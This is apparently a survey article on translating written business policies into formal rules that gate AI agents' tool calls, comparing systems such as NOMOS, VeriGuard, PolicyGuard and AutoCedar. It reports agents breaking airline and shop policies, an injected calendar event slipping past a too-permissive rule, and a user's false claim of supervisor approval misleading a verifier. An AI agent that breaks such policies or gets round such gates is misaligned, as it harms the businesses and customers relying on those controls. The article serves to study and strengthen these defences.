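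The first of these defects would have prevented the shop's agent from doing anything for anyone. In a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked. The leading commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

With the airline's 10 rules in force, the share of the agent's record changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, measured against a separate set of 16 rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The agent made only a third as many changes, because the gate blocked 226 attempts, but the share of runs that completed the task without breaking any of the 16 rules rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. At the shop, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no clear change in how many tasks the agent completed.

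### Rules that work but are wrong

None of those checks compares the rule with the policy text, so a rule can pass them all and mean the opposite of its clause. Under the telephone company's policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where an agent without a gate had succeeded.

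Replay detects a rule that refuses nearly everything, but it didn't flag the basic economy ban, which wrongly stops customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights even though the airline allows it. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it either.

Rules that allow too much are harder to notice. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections in the shop's policy, and 21 of the shop's 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that no compiled rule covered. The researchers' own checker had missed violations of those two clauses until they audited it. In a test with a travel assistant, the written policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change, so when a user asked the agent to send an email,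 an attacker's event got into the user's calendar. Another run of the compiler on the same policy had produced a rule that would have blocked the event.

### Proofs and checklists

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a stronger guarantee. A language model turns a request, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, into a Python function and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks a plausible answer itself if no user is available. It then generates and runs tests. Finally, a verification program tries to prove

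{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

which means that if the conditions *C*pre hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*post will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again.

A successful proof shows that the function fits the conditions, but a model wrote both. If the model wrongly assumed in both that a supplier's address counts as a company address, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand. A model also supplies the function's inputs while the agent is running, so even a correct function may receive the wrong list of recipients.

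The experiments don't show what the proof adds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system cut the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero, but a step-by-step breakdown shows that the rate had already reached zero before the proof step. Asking a model whether each action complied also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed 40.2% of its tasks instead of 63.3%.

*PolicyGuard* describes a system in which a model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool. Before every call that changes a record, a model reads the whole conversation, the checklist and the original policy, so it doesn't rely on the translation alone, and marks each item as met or not met. This suits the airline because 29 of its 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. With this system, the share of airline tasks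 that GPT 5.4 completed on all four attempts rose from 46% to 58%.

The checklist evidently didn't capture everything in the original policy. When the researchers removed the policy and made the checklist binding, the verifier blocked 60.1% of calls instead of 44.1%, and the success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 44.2% to 28.8%.

If the rules stay in their original text, a model has to judge every change. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this verifier and found that conversations took 74% longer than with their gate, with no clear difference in task success. Users can also mislead a model. When a user falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the PolicyGuard agent got 21 of 24 refusal tasks right on all four attempts, down from all 24 without the claim.

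### How researchers score meaning

Some studies use other models to judge whether a translation is correct. Zhong, Huang and Du (2025), in *AgentODRL*, tested translation into ODRL on 770 short texts. They built the set from 70 examples by having Gemini 2.5 Pro vary the parties, data and settings, then reviewed the results. Their system uses separate agents to split up texts that contain several policies, resolve cross-references between clauses and write the ODRL. A validator scores the grammar. To score the meaning, one model lists the points in the original text and two others rate how well the ODRL policy reflects each point.

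GPT-4.1 scored 99.9% for grammar and 97.9% for meaning. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 92.0% for grammar but only 72.4% for meaning, so a weak model can write grammatical policies that get the meaning wrong. Even high scores don't show that the policies would give the right answers, because the judges compare texts and don't test the policies on requests. They could give Billie's song licence full marks for mentioning the song, the payment and the two euros, although ODRL doesn't settle whether she has to pay again on Tuesday.

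A solver can establish whether two Cedar policies allow the same requests, so a translation into Cedar can be checked exactly against a reference policy. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that the model didn't see. When simply asked for a policy, the model matched the reference in 132 cases (66%). With the paper's system, the same model matched it in 178 (89%).

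Their system settles what the text means before it writes the policy. A model proposes one small Cedar condition for each sentence, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. A program then combines the approved conditions into a floor *F*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *C*, the most that it may allow. If *S*(*P*) is the set of requests that policy *P* allows, the solver checks that

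*F* ⊆ *S*(*P*) ⊆ *C*

In one example, a musician lets her band and her producer download an album, except for tracks under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver returned a request that the policy should have blocked, in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The model receives such counterexamples with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

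The system finished 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed the solver's checks. Nineteen were still wrong because the approved conditions were wrong. Seventeen of those allowed something the reference policy denied, an error that is more dangerous than a wrongful denial and less likely to be reported by users. Real documents may cause more errors, since the 200 requirements were unusually explicit and a model had written them from structured specifications.

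A third kind of score, the share of agent runs that a policy blocks, can mislead because a policy that blocked every change would score 100%. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. A program checked the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and a model judged its meaning. When they replayed recorded agent runs, the policy blocked 94% to 100% of those in which the agent tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary tasks.

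### An approval that comes too late

Under the shop's rule 2, refunds over 200 dollars need a manager's prior approval. A model could easily lose the word "prior":

```
Intended:
ALWAYS (FORALL order, amount.
    (refund(order, amount) AND amount > 200)
        IMPLIES ONCE approval(order, amount))

Mistranslated:
ALWAYS (FORALL order, amount.
    (refund(order, amount) AND amount > 200)
        IMPLIES (ONCE approval(order, amount)
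            OR EVENTUALLY approval(order, amount)))
```

`ONCE` looks back from the moment of the refund and `EVENTUALLY` looks forward, so the second formula accepts an approval given at any time. Both formulas are valid, and a syntax checker accepts either. They agree on the two cases that most people would think of first:

| What happens to a 350-dollar refund | Intended rule | Mistranslated rule |
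|---|---|---|
| Approved at 9:00, paid at 10:00 | Complies | Complies |
| Paid at 10:00, never approved | Violation | Violation |
| Paid at 10:00, approved at 15:00 | Violation | Complies |

Test cases would expose the mistake only if they included the third row. Some systems also have a model write the tests, and a model that missed "prior" once may miss it again and write a test that lets the late approval pass. Replaying old conversations flags rules that refuse too much, so it wouldn't help much with this one, which refuses too little.

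A solver can search for the third row, but it needs something to compare the formula with. An engineer could have it check whether any refund over 200 dollars can come before its approval, but she would have to suspect that problem first. Or the shop could have two models translate the rule independently, then use the solver to look for a sequence of events that one version allows and the other forbids. The solver would find a payment followed by an approval if only one model had made the mistake, but it would find nothing if both had.

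Translating a formula back into prose can expose errors if the wording keeps the detail. Suppose a formula wrongly allows a manager to approve a refund after it is paid. A model that sees only this formula might write "a manager must approve every refund over 200 dollars, before or after it is paid", and a manager reading that would object at once. It might also write "refunds over 200 dollars need a manager's approval", which sounds right and hides the error. A fixed template that always states the timing would be safer than a fluent summary.

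**Human review** of the formula requires someone who knows that `EVENTUALLY` refers to the future. A manager probably doesn't know this, and an engineer who does may not know that the order of events matters to the shop. The third row of the table is easier to review than either formula, because a manager can say whether it is acceptable without learning any logic. It is probably most useful to have a solver find the cases where plausible translations differ and a manager decide them.

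### What the guarantee covers

A tool-call gate that enforced the mistranslated rule perfectly would still allow refunds before a manager had approved them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, raises this problem more generally. It argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce policies outside it. But existing systems that translate ordinary language into formal policies typically rely on a model call whose output nobody validates, so the untrusted model still writes the rules that determine which actions are allowed.

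The paper defines a correct translation by what it calls mutual entailment. If *N* is the written policy and *P* the formal one, then for every situation *s* that the system can reach and every request *r*,

*N* allows *r* in *s* ⇔ *P* allows *r* in *s*

No program can directly check whether a formal rule matches the written one, because written rules are often ambiguous. A model can estimate whether the two agree, but its estimate may also be wrong.

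This is a sound objection to calling such a system "provably safe", but the gate is still useful. NOMOS's airline rules contained at least one known mistake and still prevented most violations. An error in a formal policy also stays the same from call to call, so anyone can inspect it, and one correction fixes it for every later call. An agent, by contrast, may misread a prompt in one conversation and not the next. It is dangerous to treat the gate's reliability as evidence that the policy is right, especially since most of AutoCedar's errors made the policy too permissive.

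*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research, one of which is to define what the words in a policy refer to, such as which data count as "sensitive". In AutoCedar's album example, if the system records "band member" as a user's role without recording which band, a member of any band may download the tracks. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the mistake. The shop would likewise have to define "approval", for example as an entry in the approvals database that only a manager can create.

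Restricting the formal language, or the form of the written policy, can also prevent mistakes. When Yu and colleagues let the model phrase rules freely, it sometimes reversed their meaning, and they report that this stopped once it had to choose from a fixed list. For refunds, the shop could use a language that refers only to the past. Without `EVENTUALLY`, no model could write the late-approval rule. The shop would lose little, since a gate that can only allow or refuse calls can't enforce rules about the future anyway, but it would need another notation for rule 4's reporting deadline.

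The third is a limit on how far the formal policy can differ from the written one, which none of these systems offers. An error rate measured on a benchmark, such as AutoCedar's 19 in 197, may not hold for a particular company's rulebook.

### Who can approve a translation

All of these methods rely on a reviewer. Miculicich and colleagues leave the final check to the user. Vatsa and colleagues let either a person or a model approve each condition, though they haven't yet tested their system with human reviewers. People review poorly when they face long lists of technical prompts, and the position paper counts users and administrators among the weak points of any security system.

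A language model isn't an obvious replacement for a hand-written checker. To audit theirs, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 of the agents' changes to records against the same clauses. The model and the checker disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the transcript showed that the model had the facts wrong, for example by ruling that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline, while the checker was wrong in 3.

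Another 43 disagreements were about what the policy meant, including 24 about whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. Neither an engineer nor a better model can find the answer in the text, because the airline never decided it. The shop's rule 2 has similar gaps, so a manager has to decide which order an approval covers and how long it lasts before anyone can approve a translation of the rule.
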